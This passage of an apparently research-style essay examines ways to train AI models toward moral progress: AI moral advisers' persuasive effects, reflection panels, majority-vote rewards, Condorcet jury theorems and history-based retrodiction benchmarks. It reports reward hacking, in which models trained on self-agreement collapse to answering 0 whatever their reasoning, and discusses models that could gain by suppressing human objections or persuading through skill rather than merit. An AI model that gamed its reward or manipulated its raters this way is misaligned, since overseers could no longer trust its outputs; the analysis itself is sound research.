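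utilitarian inclination U = c − i

deontological inclination D = i / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects 90% of the acts when the theories agree and 60% when they conflict has U = 0.3 and D = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. The table gives the average results on a standardized scale.

| Adviser and inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological adviser, deontological inclination | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
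| Utilitarian adviser, utilitarian inclination | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each adviser shifted people by about one standard deviation towards its own theory, and two weeks later 72% of one shift and 81% of the other remained. Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological shift faded while the utilitarian one was stable. But the declines were 0.23 and 0.16, with about 60 people per group, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

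A second study, with 274 Americans, added a comparison group who judged the dilemmas alone. Each adviser again moved people by about 0.6 relative to this group. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the advisers had not been asked to discuss. The deontological adviser, by strengthening people's deontological inclination, reduced their agreement with ten of the policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues suggest that thinking in terms of rules makes people reluctant to endorse any new policy that might violate one. The utilitarian adviser had no consistent effect on agreement with the policies. This study had no follow-up, so it is unclear whether the effect on policy views lasted.

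### Did people reflect, or did the advisers just succeed?

Lyu and colleagues take the two-week result to mean that participants internalized the advisers' arguments. The result makes mere politeness an unlikely explanation, although participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered their answers. But a change can last whether it came from careful thought or skilled manipulation, so we can't tell from its persistence which one caused it.

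Opposite advisers were about equally successful, which is more revealing. If people were following the better argument, one adviser should have had an advantage, unless the arguments were equally good. That is possible here, since philosophers have argued about these theories for centuries. But the comparison suggests a general test. If a system moves one panel 20 points towards a view, and an equally skilled opponent moves a similar panel 18 points away from it, most of the 20 points reflect the power to persuade. Only the 2-point difference might reflect the merits of the view, and even that could come from the panels' existing sympathies.

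Researchers can also test whether arguments matter by removing them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment with the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would save five people. When ChatGPT advised pushing him and gave an argument, 70% of participants thought it was right to push. When it gave the same advice without an argument, 77% did. The difference was not statistically significant, so the argument evidently added little. The experiment tested only a single piece of advice on one dilemma, and people may pay more attention to reasons in a long conversation.

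Another approach is to measure views throughout the conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5, which always argued against their initial position. About half barely moved, ending an average of 4 points from where they began on a 100-point scale. The rest ended about 44 points away, after a large early shift that partly reversed. An average across all participants would have hidden both patterns. An early jump looks more like a reaction than careful weighing, though the first message may have contained the best argument.

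A developer could also tell participants afterwards that the adviser had instructions to argue for one side. The developer could then give them the strongest objections and ask for their views again. This should weaken views that depended on trusting the adviser, while views that people hold for good reasons should mostly survive.

### Safeguards and the pressure that remains

**Opposed advisers.** In the experiments with moral advisers, each participant met only one adviser. Letting everyone talk to both would expose omissions and make it harder for either adviser to control the order of topics. But both can overlook the same things, particularly if they are versions of the same model. A deontologist and a utilitarian might argue about whether to push the stranger without asking who else has a stake in the decision. If the advisers are equally persuasive, their effects may also cancel out,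 leaving people with the views they started with, so the score would again mostly measure current opinion.

A developer could have one group reflect with the system, then ask people who have never interacted with it to judge the group's conclusion. As with anonymous raters, the system can't adapt to these judges individually, but if they read its arguments, training will still favour whatever persuades most people. If they see only the conclusion, they have to make the kind of quick judgment that reflection was meant to replace. Independent people could prepare the material instead, but they would then choose what the judges see. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so it may also be hard to find judges whose views no similar system has already influenced.

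Panel members could approve the method, including the reading list, the order of topics and the time for discussion, before anyone knows the result. This stops a developer from trying ten procedures and reporting the one whose result they like best, unless the developer has already tried them in private. People could still choose a method because they can guess its result, and a model that helps write the procedure could also influence the choice. People sometimes learn that a method is bad by seeing what it recommends, so they need to be able to reject it later. A reasonable compromise is to let them revise the method once, publish both versions and test the new one on questions they haven't seen.

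Yudkowsky's greater trust in warnings suggests using reflection as a veto. A considered objection could block a change in a model's moral views, while approval beyond a fixed level would earn no further reward. The model would gain nothing by raising people's enthusiasm beyond that level, but it would still gain by keeping them from thinking of objections. A veto also favours existing practice, and in 1752 Newton and his fellow captains would presumably have used theirs to protect the slave trade.

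People could approve one modest change at a time, each close enough to their present views for them to understand it. The moral graph has this structure, and Klingefjord and colleagues found that participants mostly accepted rankings that placed another value one step above their own. It is unclear whether they would also accept the end of a long chain. If each approved step has an independent 5% chance of being a mistake, a chain of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). A system that chooses which steps to propose could raise this risk, because it only has to find a route on which every step looks reasonable.

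## What happens when a model is trained toward agreement?

Guided reflection gives the guide a lot of influence. A developer could reduce that influence by asking many reasoners the same moral question separately and counting how many reach the same answer. The reasoners could be people, different models or repeated runs of one model. The count is easy to turn into a reward, because the developer can reward the most common answer without knowing which answer is right.

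### When a majority is more reliable than its members

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote picks the right one of two answers. Suppose there are n judges, where n is odd. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

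where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. With five judges who are each right 70% of the time, there is a 31% chance that exactly three are right, a 36% chance that four are and a 17% chance that all five are. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time.

If four of the judges copy the fifth, the majority is right only 70% of the time, because there is only one judgment. The majority can also do worse than a single judge. If the judges all grew up with the same prejudice, each might be right only 30% of the time on a certain question. Even if they vote independently, the majority is then right just 16% of the time, and adding more judges with the same prejudice lowers that further.

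| How often the majority is right | One judge | Five judges | 25 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges, each right 70% of the time | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| Judges who all copy one of them | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Independent judges with a shared blind spot | 30% | 16% | 2% |

Condorcet concluded that larger groups are more reliable and that enormous groups are practically infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes both conclusions as influential but controversial. Other theorems imply that a small group can be best, or that even an enormous group makes mistakes.

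Shared blind spots on a few questions can limit the accuracy of a large group. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on most questions but only 30% of the time on one question in five. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall. But as the panel grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 80% instead of 100%, because a large panel gets nearly all the blind-spot questions wrong. These errors are hard to detect from the votes, since a large panel splits about 80–20 for the right answer on ordinary questions and about 70–30 for the wrong answer on the others, which is a clear majority in both cases.

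*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. The blind-spot example shows how this tension can arise. People who share an education and a body of evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are independent only if we consider one question at a time and hold fixed everything they share. But on questions where what they share is misleading, each of them is more likely to be wrong than right.

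Repeated runs of one model are an extreme case because they differ only in the random choice of words. A thousand runs give a precise estimate of the model's most common answer but no evidence from outside the model.

Condorcet's theorem also requires that there is a right answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. A relativist would reject this assumption for moral questions. A moral realist would accept it but still have to show that moral reasoners are more often right than wrong.

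### Would careful moral reasoners agree?

Huemer argues from history that people have some ability to recognize moral truths. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016), he responds to skeptics who explain moral beliefs by emotion, culture or natural selection, none of which seems likely to lead to moral truth. He argues that these influences cannot explain the long shift towards liberal values. He thinks the best explanation is that people can sometimes see moral truths by intuition, much as they see mathematical truths, and that societies slowly correct their mistakes.

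Huemer's claim is modest. He allows that only a small minority of moral beliefs may be knowledge and that culture and genes strongly influence the rest. He also has broad values in mind: people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong.

Huemer treats societies as the judges in Condorcet's theorem, so it matters whether they judged independently. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organization Forethought, points out that many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. It also cites the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval may well be sincere, but it is weak evidence about whether polygamy is wrong, because the change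 began with outside pressure.

Philosophers have also offered explanations of the trend that don't involve moral truth. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that there is a gap in Nathan Cofnas's proposal that self-interest drove the change. Hopster, in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, claims that the historical data better fit the view that there are no mind-independent moral truths. A realist could reply that a belief can serve people's interests and also be true, but if it spread because it served those interests, its spread would be weak evidence of its truth.

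Forethought doubts that people would converge on the right moral view even with superintelligent advisers. It gives four reasons why present agreement tells us little about this:

- People agree on goods such as health partly because health is useful for almost any goal. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants can both support a vaccine, but they would build very different ideal societies.
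- People who express unusual moral views risk disapproval, so many keep quiet or adopt the majority's view.
- Hardly anyone has reflected for long. Two people who set off from the same place in different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but not after 100 miles.
- Present agreement is only partial. Two views might share their first priorities, such as curing easily treated diseases and ending extreme poverty, but later reach a point where a nearly ideal future for one rules out a nearly ideal future for the other.

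Its main argument covers both possibilities about moral truth. If there is an objective moral truth, it would probably strike most people as very strange, so they might refuse to accept it or act on it. If there isn't, people have no common target, so they would have to settle a huge number of details the same way by chance. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are most pleasant and what kinds of brain can have them.

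These positions conflict less than they seem to. Huemer defends agreement on broad values, while Forethought asks for agreement precise enough to design a nearly ideal future. Careful reasoners could all reject slavery and still disagree about the moral status of insects or the ideal population size. If so, a convergence score is more useful for identifying serious wrongs than for settling finer questions. Forethought's point about strangeness also suggests a problem with using the score as a reward. If the best moral view would seem strange to most reasoners, a model that reached it early would be in the minority, and training would push it back towards the majority view.

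### Rewarding the majority's answer

The cleanest evidence about training for agreement comes from mathematics, where researchers can check the majority answer against an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the model separately on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems outside the training data.

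At first, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. The model's accuracy peaked at roughly double its level before training, and on two of the collections the peak essentially matched the result of training on true answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the other collections when training continued for longer.

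The reward did not reveal the collapse, because it jumped as accuracy fell. The KL divergence from the original model rose sharply at the same point. The collapsed model wrote almost random text and then gave nearly the same final answer to every problem.

Giving the same answer to every problem is one of the best possible strategies for a model that is rewarded for matching the majority vote among its own solutions. Suppose the model gives its most common answer to a problem with probability p. If it writes many solutions, that answer will almost always win the vote, so the average reward is about p. The reward is highest when p = 1, whether or not the answer is correct. A model that always answered 7 would need no mathematical ability to earn 1 each time, the same reward as a model that solved every problem correctly.

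The early gains come from a related effect. Suppose 60% of the model's answers to a problem are right, and each update doubles the odds of the leading answer. Over three updates, the share of right answers rises to 75%, 86% and then 92%. But if 60% of the answers contain the same mistake, the mistake spreads just as fast. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this sharpening and shows that it helps when the model's initial confidence correlates with correctness and fails badly when it doesn't.

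Sharpening alone would make the model settle on one answer for each problem. Shafayat and colleagues saw this when they trained on just 30 problems: the reward stopped providing new information, and accuracy remained high. They suspect that a large collection is more dangerous because the constant supply of new problems favours a simple habit that works on all of them.

### The model that answered 0

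Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw the same habit in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. Majority voting helped at first, but performance collapsed after about 500 steps. When asked at step 846 how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Every run agreed on 0 for both questions, so both answers received the full reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had warned that a model could exploit majority voting in this way.

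The model could still do the science, but its final answers no longer depended on its reasoning. Similarly, a model might discuss both sides of a moral dilemma thoughtfully but always conclude that reasonable people can disagree. An answer of 0 grams of sugar is obviously wrong, but a reader who saw only one of the moral answers might think it was wise.

In these experiments, majority voting helped only the models with extra training in mathematics. Rahman and colleagues later got it to work with a small Llama model by first training it on worked solutions whose final answers were known to be correct. The method needed no answer key during voting but benefited from one earlier. A developer working on morality has plenty of examples of moral reasoning but no agreed way to select the ones that reach the right conclusion.

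### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies, and all of them helped in mathematics. They are less promising for moral progress.

Stopping early worked well, and a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of the DAPO collection, was enough to identify the peak. If today's moral opinions were the known answers, training would stop when the model agreed with them most.

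Another remedy was to take the original model's majority answers once and keep them fixed throughout training. This kept the model from drifting towards a single answer and gave similar accuracy. On moral questions, it would train the model to repeat its original majority view more reliably rather than move beyond it.

Restricting training to the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. Researchers can find these problems without an answer key by picking those to which the model already gives mostly the same answer each time. But applied to moral questions, this method would also pick those on which the model's training texts share a prejudice.

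Other researchers have changed how the votes count. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, wanted to stop models from settling on popular wrong answers. Their method first collects a set of answers from the model, then temporarily makes a copy of the model less likely to repeat them and collects a second set. If an answer has a share p₀ of the first set and p₁ of the second, its score is

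2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁).

The method favours answers that the model keeps giving when its most common answer becomes less likely. An answer that falls from 60% to 10% scores 0.17, while one that stays at 30% scores 0.30 and is chosen instead. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the method raised average accuracy across eight tests from 44.9% to 50.9%, compared with 50.2% for ordinary majority voting and 53.5% for training on true answers. A deeply rooted prejudice would presumably also score well, since the model would have learned it from many different kinds of text.

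Zhang and colleagues reward the reasoning steps as well as the answer. They noticed that correct solutions usually head towards their own final answer early, while incorrect ones waver. A reward for steady reasoning would probably have penalized the sugar solution that reached 68.4 and then answered 0. But it would not penalize someone who argued steadily from a false premise, as defenders of slavery often did.

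### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Training on majority answers often works better than the sharpening account suggests. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that it can correct a model's answers to problems on which the majority was wrong. In their experiment, a model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as new random samples alone would produce. The model had not trained on any of the test problems, so it must have learned something useful from the problems it did train on.

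Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at a whole batch of problems instead of one at a time. At each step, the training program calculates how every problem in the batch would change the model, adds these changes together and applies the total to the model's shared parameters. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore does little harm to its own problem, and the harm depends on whether the wrong labels in the batch all push the model the same way.

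Suppose each problem pushes the model one unit in a useful direction that all the problems share, and its wrong label adds a push of three units. If the wrong pushes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel. Across 100 problems, the useful pushes add up to 100 units and the wrong ones to only about 30, because the total of n unrelated pushes grows with √n. If all the wrong pushes point the same way, they add up to 300 units and outweigh the useful ones, and a larger batch doesn't help.

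More generally, if B pushes have a typical length s and an average alignment ρ, the length L of their total is given by

L² = B·s²·(1 + (B − 1)ρ).

An alignment of 0 means the pushes are unrelated, and 1 means they all point the same way. Wilson and colleagues found an alignment of about 0.022 for the pushes from true answers, on problems where the majority was right. For the errors that majority voting introduced, it was 0.0004 or less, about as low as for a random reward. Even such a small difference matters in a large batch. With 256 pushes of length 1, the combined push has a length of about 41 at the first alignment and about 17 at the second.

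To test the explanation directly, they took the rewards based on true answers and reversed some of them. In one version, they picked which rewards to reverse at random. In the other, they reversed the same share by a consistent rule that marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect answers as right. The table shows how closely the expected update matched the update from true answers, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

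| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The values slightly above 1 come from estimation error. Random reversals leave the direction unchanged because they affect right and wrong answers equally. If the share reversed is ε, a right answer earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε. At 30%, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its original size. With the length rule, the same number of mistakes all push the model toward shorter answers, and at 30% the update points slightly away from the correct direction.

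Shared errors don't always do this much damage. An off-the-shelf reward model's errors were even more closely aligned than the length rule's, yet its update still had a match of 0.98. The damage depends on the shared error's size and direction as well as on how widely it is shared.

The experiment also doesn't show that majority voting is safe in long training runs. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps, whereas the collapse in the DAPO experiment came after hundreds. After 20 steps, training on true answers had raised the accuracy of the majority answer on a standard test from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on majority votes had raised it only to 77.2%. The errors from successive steps also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

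The two results may be compatible. Early in training, a model's mistakes on different problems are mostly unrelated, so they cancel. Once the model begins to favour one answer everywhere, its mistakes all lean toward that answer, and each update strengthens the bias. Neither team tested this account of the collapse.

It is also unclear whether developers should keep the majority answers fixed. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed answers stabilized training with few drawbacks. Wilson and colleagues found that answers from the original model were nearly as accurate as up-to-date ones but provided only 63% of the useful push, while up-to-date answers provided 98%. They measured this on a single update, so the difference may matter less over a full training run.

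### When an era shares its mistakes

None of these researchers trained a model on moral questions, so we can only infer what their results mean for morality. Some moral mistakes are like random reversals. A model may misread who broke a promise in one story and overlook a child in another. Training toward the majority should reduce such mistakes, which would be a real improvement.

The moral mistakes of an era are more like the length rule. If a model learned only from English texts written before 1750, slavery would come up in questions about runaways, wills, debts, insurance and punishment. The model's errors on these questions would all have the same source, because the texts mostly ignored the interests of enslaved people. A larger batch with more varied questions would not cancel those errors.

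The formula from Wilson and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. In a very large batch, if the pushes have similar lengths, the size of the misdirected part relative to the useful part is

ε·√(ρₑ/ρ),

where ε is now the share of questions on which the majority is wrong, ρₑ is the alignment of the errors and ρ is the alignment of the pushes from right answers. Suppose the era is wrong on only 5% of questions, but those errors have an alignment of 0.5. With ρ = 0.02, close to the measured value, the misdirected part is a quarter as large as the useful part. The model could then improve on most questions while its prejudice grew stronger, and an average score would show only the improvement. The 5% and the 0.5 are invented, and nobody has measured how closely moral errors align, because that would require knowing the right answers. Researchers could get closer by repeating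 the measurement on common factual misconceptions, which Wilson and colleagues name as a likely case of failure.

A developer might try to avoid shared errors by choosing more varied models, such as ones trained on texts from different periods and cultures. This should help with prejudices specific to one place or time. But rewarding the models for agreeing would gradually make them less varied. The developer could also raise agreement without any training, by leaving out models that disagree. If eight of ten models give the same verdict, dropping the other two raises agreement from 80% to 100%.

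Variety also has limits, because very different societies have made some of the same moral errors. Huemer notes that Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, and that the Bible exempts a master from punishment if a slave he has beaten recovers within a day or two. Most members of a panel drawn from ancient Athens, ancient Israel and eighteenth-century Liverpool would probably have accepted slavery.

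## What happens when a model is trained to fit the history of moral change?

When everyone on a panel makes the same mistake, their agreement can't correct it, but people sometimes correct it later. About eighty years after John Newton's last slaving voyage, Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire. A retrodiction score tests whether a method could have predicted such changes from earlier data.

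If a method given only texts written up to 1800 moves toward abolition, it has reached a conclusion that most governments rejected at the time, and it can't have copied that conclusion from later texts. How far this result justifies trusting the method on open questions, such as how to treat farm animals, depends partly on the cutoff date. By 1800 British abolitionists had been campaigning for over a decade, so the method could succeed by detecting a movement that was already growing. Texts up to 1700 would contain a few isolated protests, such as one by Quakers in Pennsylvania in 1688, so the method would have to infer much more.

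### Prediction and accommodation

A theory predicts a fact if its authors developed it without using that fact, and accommodates the fact if they adjusted the theory to fit it. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that prediction is often better evidence for a theory, because accommodation risks overfitting. Any set of data mixes a real pattern with accidents, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit both, which makes its forecasts for new cases less accurate. A theory that predicts facts its authors never used has probably avoided this problem, but a good fit to facts they did use doesn't show whether the theory overfits. Hitchcock and Sober added that the difference can disappear if we know the theory's authors guarded against overfitting in some other way, for instance by penalizing complicated theories.

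Overfitting is hard to guard against with moral history because a language model has billions of adjustable numbers and there are only a few large moral changes to fit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a method is sound, meaning it has learned something real about how moral views improve. A sound method gets the direction of all five past changes in a test right 90% of the time. An unsound method guesses each direction and gets all five right one time in 32. If the developer never used the five cases and the method passes, the chance that it is sound rises from 10% to 76%. If the developer trained the method until it got all five right, any method would pass, so passing leaves the chance at 10%. Trying many methods and keeping one that passes has a similar effect, because among 50 unsound methods there is an 80% chance that at least one passes.

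Even after an honest pass, the probability that the method is sound may be much lower than 76%, because the five changes may not be independent. Abolition, votes for women, the end of legal segregation and the acceptance of same-sex couples all gave people rights that others already had. A method whose only rule was to extend rights would get all four right from a single lucky guess. If an unsound method has a 50% chance of guessing that rule, a pass raises the probability that the method is sound to only 17%.

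### Nine centuries in a benchmark

ProgressGym turned retrodiction into a score that developers can train on. Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. They then further trained copies of two sizes of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, each on text from a single century. The resulting 18 historical models, two for each of nine centuries, stand in for the people of the time.

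To compare the models' values, they wrote and collected 5,104 questions. One is whether being a team player is more important than expressing oneself, and another is whether a student who missed an assignment should invent a family tragedy. They then combined the answers into 19 numbers, each measuring one dimension of morality or worldview, such as loyalty to one's group.

The benchmark sets three tasks:

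- PG-Follow tests whether an AI system can keep its values close to those of each century in turn.
- PG-Predict tests whether its values come close to those of later centuries when it has seen only the preferences of earlier ones.
- PG-Coevolve adds influence in the other direction, by training the stand-ins for people on the AI system's answers.

PG-Predict is the retrodiction test. Its score is

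U = Σₙ Σₘ max ⟨φ(ŝₖ), φ(θₙ)⟩, with the maximum taken over all centuries k ≥ m.

Here θₙ is the AI system at time step n, ŝₖ is the historical model for century k, and φ converts a model into its 19 numbers. The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. For each century m, the benchmark finds the AI system's closest match among century m and all later ones and adds that similarity to the total. A perfect score is 45.

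This favours later values. With three centuries, for example, similarity to the last can count three times, but similarity to the first can count only once. An AI system with similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 to the first, second and third centuries scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, because its closest match is always the third. If the similarities are reversed, it scores 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0.

The formula does not account for whether the later values are better. Slavery had largely died out in England by about 1200, yet by the middle of the eighteenth century Britain was one of the largest slave-trading nations. The formula would have rewarded a method that correctly forecast this growing tolerance of slavery from medieval texts.

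A method can also get a perfect score without predicting anything. The last century is among the options in every term of the sum, so an AI system that ignored the historical data and always gave the twenty-first-century model's answers would get the full 45. Training on this score therefore moves a model toward present-day opinion, although the purpose was to find out how to improve on it.

### Extrapolating moral views

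Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of method. The simpler kind trains the AI system on each century's preferences in turn. The other extrapolates from past centuries to forecast preferences, then trains the system on the forecast.

The forecast works on pairs of answers to the same question. A pair gets +1 if a century's model prefers the first answer and −1 if it prefers the second. If the value was a in the previous century and b in the latest, a straight line through the two gives 2b − a for the next century. When the preference has just changed from −1 to +1, the forecast is 3, which means a strong preference for the first answer. The training data then contains that pair three times instead of once, with a limit of five copies. If the preference hasn't changed, the forecast stays the same.

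A more elaborate version fits a curve through the last three centuries and forecasts two centuries ahead. According to the theorem in the paper, if the values for those centuries are a, b and c, from oldest to latest, the forecast is 3a − 8b + 6c. If one century's model approves of torture (+1) and the next two condemn it (−1 each), the forecast is 3 + 8 − 6 = 5, or strong approval. This happens because the curve has to bend to pass through all three points, and it keeps bending afterwards.

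The table gives the PG-Predict scores. Each system used either RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It either built on the model from the previous century or started afresh each century.

| Method | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Following, building on the last model | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Following, starting afresh | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Straight line, building on the last model | 5.1 | 31.3 |
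| Straight line, starting afresh | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Curve, building on the last model | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Curve, starting afresh | 29.5 | 29.8 |

Simple following predicted best with DPO, although the differences were small, and the curve predicted best with RLHF. But the RLHF scores may mostly reflect which methods kept the model working. Repeated training sometimes destroyed a model's ability to follow instructions, and a round in which that happens earns no points. For this reason, neither form of extrapolation could finish PG-Coevolve with RLHF. With RLHF, the curve even beat simple following at the task of following, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the curve's greater stability.

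They describe the results as exploratory and "far from conclusive". The experiments used only the smaller models, and the texts are overwhelmingly in English. The mix of sources also changes from century to century, so an apparent change in values may instead reflect a change in which texts survive. They also warn that optimizing a single flawed measure of progress risks overoptimization, citing experiments by Gao and colleagues.

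They mention another limitation, which affects any method of this kind. Extrapolation can strengthen or weaken a preference between answers already on the list, but it can't add an answer nobody has thought of. New concepts seem to have driven much of past moral progress. A thirteenth-century forecaster could have extended every trend correctly and still not arrived at the idea of universal human rights.

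### Historical models with a modern base

Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on medieval text after it had already been trained on modern text, and further training doesn't necessarily remove what a model learned earlier. They also used another modern model to clean the old documents and translate them into modern English. One sample text they print, dated 1269, opens with a modern transcriber's note about how italics are marked. The thirteenth-century model's answer to a question about God and the king described the king in many monarchies as "often considered to be appointed by God". A modern encyclopedia might describe the belief that way, but someone who held it would simply say that God appoints kings.

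The models for all nine centuries had very similar values on some dimensions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the models' shared modern base could explain the similarity equally well. The researchers acknowledge that the models seem to have limited ability to reflect historical trends, and later trained a second set to try to improve it.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested how well modern models can imitate writing from 1905 to 1914. They gave GPT-4o passages from the period and asked it to continue in the same style. A program that estimates when a text was written placed most of the results in the twenty-first century, even when the prompt included twenty examples. Further training on period passages worked much better, and a smaller version of GPT-4o trained this way fooled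 the program.

It didn't fool expert readers as often. They saw four answers to each question, one from a real book and three from models, and had to pick the real one. They chose the real answer 56% of the time and the specially trained model's answer 30% of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, these shares would have been about equal. The readers had trouble too, especially with moral attitudes, where they faced questions like "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Qiu and colleagues trained their models on far more old text than this experiment used, so their models may be less anachronistic, but the experiment suggests that it is easier to imitate a period's style than to reproduce how people thought at the time.

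Anachronism makes retrodiction too easy a test, because a model trained on text about abolition can "predict" abolition from that text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem under the name lookahead bias.

### A trend line and a reversal

Opinion surveys avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers asked the questions at the time and don't need a model to reconstruct the answers. The General Social Survey's *homosex* question, for example, asks Americans about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. The share who answered "not wrong at all" rose from 42% in 2010 to 62% in 2021, or about 1.8 points a year. Extending that trend in a straight line gives about 67% for 2024.

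*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) gives the actual figure as 54.7%. The preprint also reports a forecast by GPT-4o, which was given six earlier figures from the series and told to act as a social scientist in 2021. The model predicted 69%, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 72%. Its forecast was off by 14 points and the straight line was off by almost 13, whereas a forecast of no change since 2021 would have been off by only 7. The model could not have seen the answer, because its training data ended in October 2023 and the 2024 results had only just come out when NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) announced them in June 2025.

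Another of Ghenis's experiments looks more encouraging. An older OpenAI model forecast the 2024 answers to 16 survey questions from a 2010 starting point. Its average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change, and it got the direction right for at least 14 of the questions. However, the model's training data ran to September 2021, so, as Ghenis acknowledges, the data may have covered most of the changes the model was supposed to predict. The model did worse on some of the faster changes, such as support for abortion rights, which rose by 16 points rather than the 2 it had forecast.

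One possible reason for the fall in 2024 is the survey's move from face-to-face interviews to a mainly online format, in which people may answer more candidly. But most of the fall came after that switch, since by Ghenis's account the 2022 survey was also mainly online, and the General Social Survey's counts for that year still give 61%. Other possible reasons are the political climate of an election year and a backlash against earlier gains. Acceptance had not collapsed by May 2025, when Gallup (2025), which asks a different question, found that 64% of Americans considered same-sex relations morally acceptable.

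Ghenis argues that the fall is probably short-term noise in a rise that has lasted almost fifty years. This may well be right, but Ghenis acknowledges in the preprint that the explanation came after the result, so it accommodates the result rather than predicting it. Someone who counts every rise as part of the trend and every fall as noise will never find evidence against the trend.

An earlier reversal went the other way. In the General Social Survey's raw counts, acceptance fell from 15.9% in 1976 to 11.9% in 1987. A straight line through those two points reaches zero in about 2019, but the actual figure for 2018 was 57%. A model trained in 1987 to fit the previous eleven years would have predicted that acceptance would keep falling toward zero, and the developer could not have detected the error from its score.

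More data would help with ordinary forecasting errors. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026), for example, builds a dataset that follows the values of demographic groups across several survey waves and includes questions about emerging issues. But even a perfect forecast would be an odd training target. A model trained on the 2021 figures and updated with those from 2024 would have become less accepting of same-sex relations, and few people who regarded the earlier rise as progress would call that an improvement. Ghenis also denies that forecasts have moral authority, and would use them only to inform democratic debate.

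### Models that have read only old text

The cleanest way to keep a model from learning about later events and views is to train it from the start on old documents. Talkie was trained this way on texts that stop at the end of 1930. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters, on English texts published between 1700 and 1913. If a model like this moved toward a moral view that became common only after its texts end, its developers would have real evidence that it had predicted the change.

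Some later information still gets into these models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that their model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. One of TypewriterLM's answers reflected information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this leak to library records that date a journal by the year of its first issue, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter. The leak concerns one of the moral changes that a retrodiction test would be most likely to include.

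To measure leakage, several models were asked about historical events from before and after each model's cutoff. The table gives the share of events that each model could explain, whether or not it could also give the year.

| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger chat dataset | 20.3% | 0.6% |

The leakage is low, though partly because the models know little history of any kind. Luo and colleagues also note that leaked social values are harder to detect than leaked facts. A question about who was president in 1936 has a right answer, but nobody can say exactly how a person in 1913 should have felt about the British Empire.

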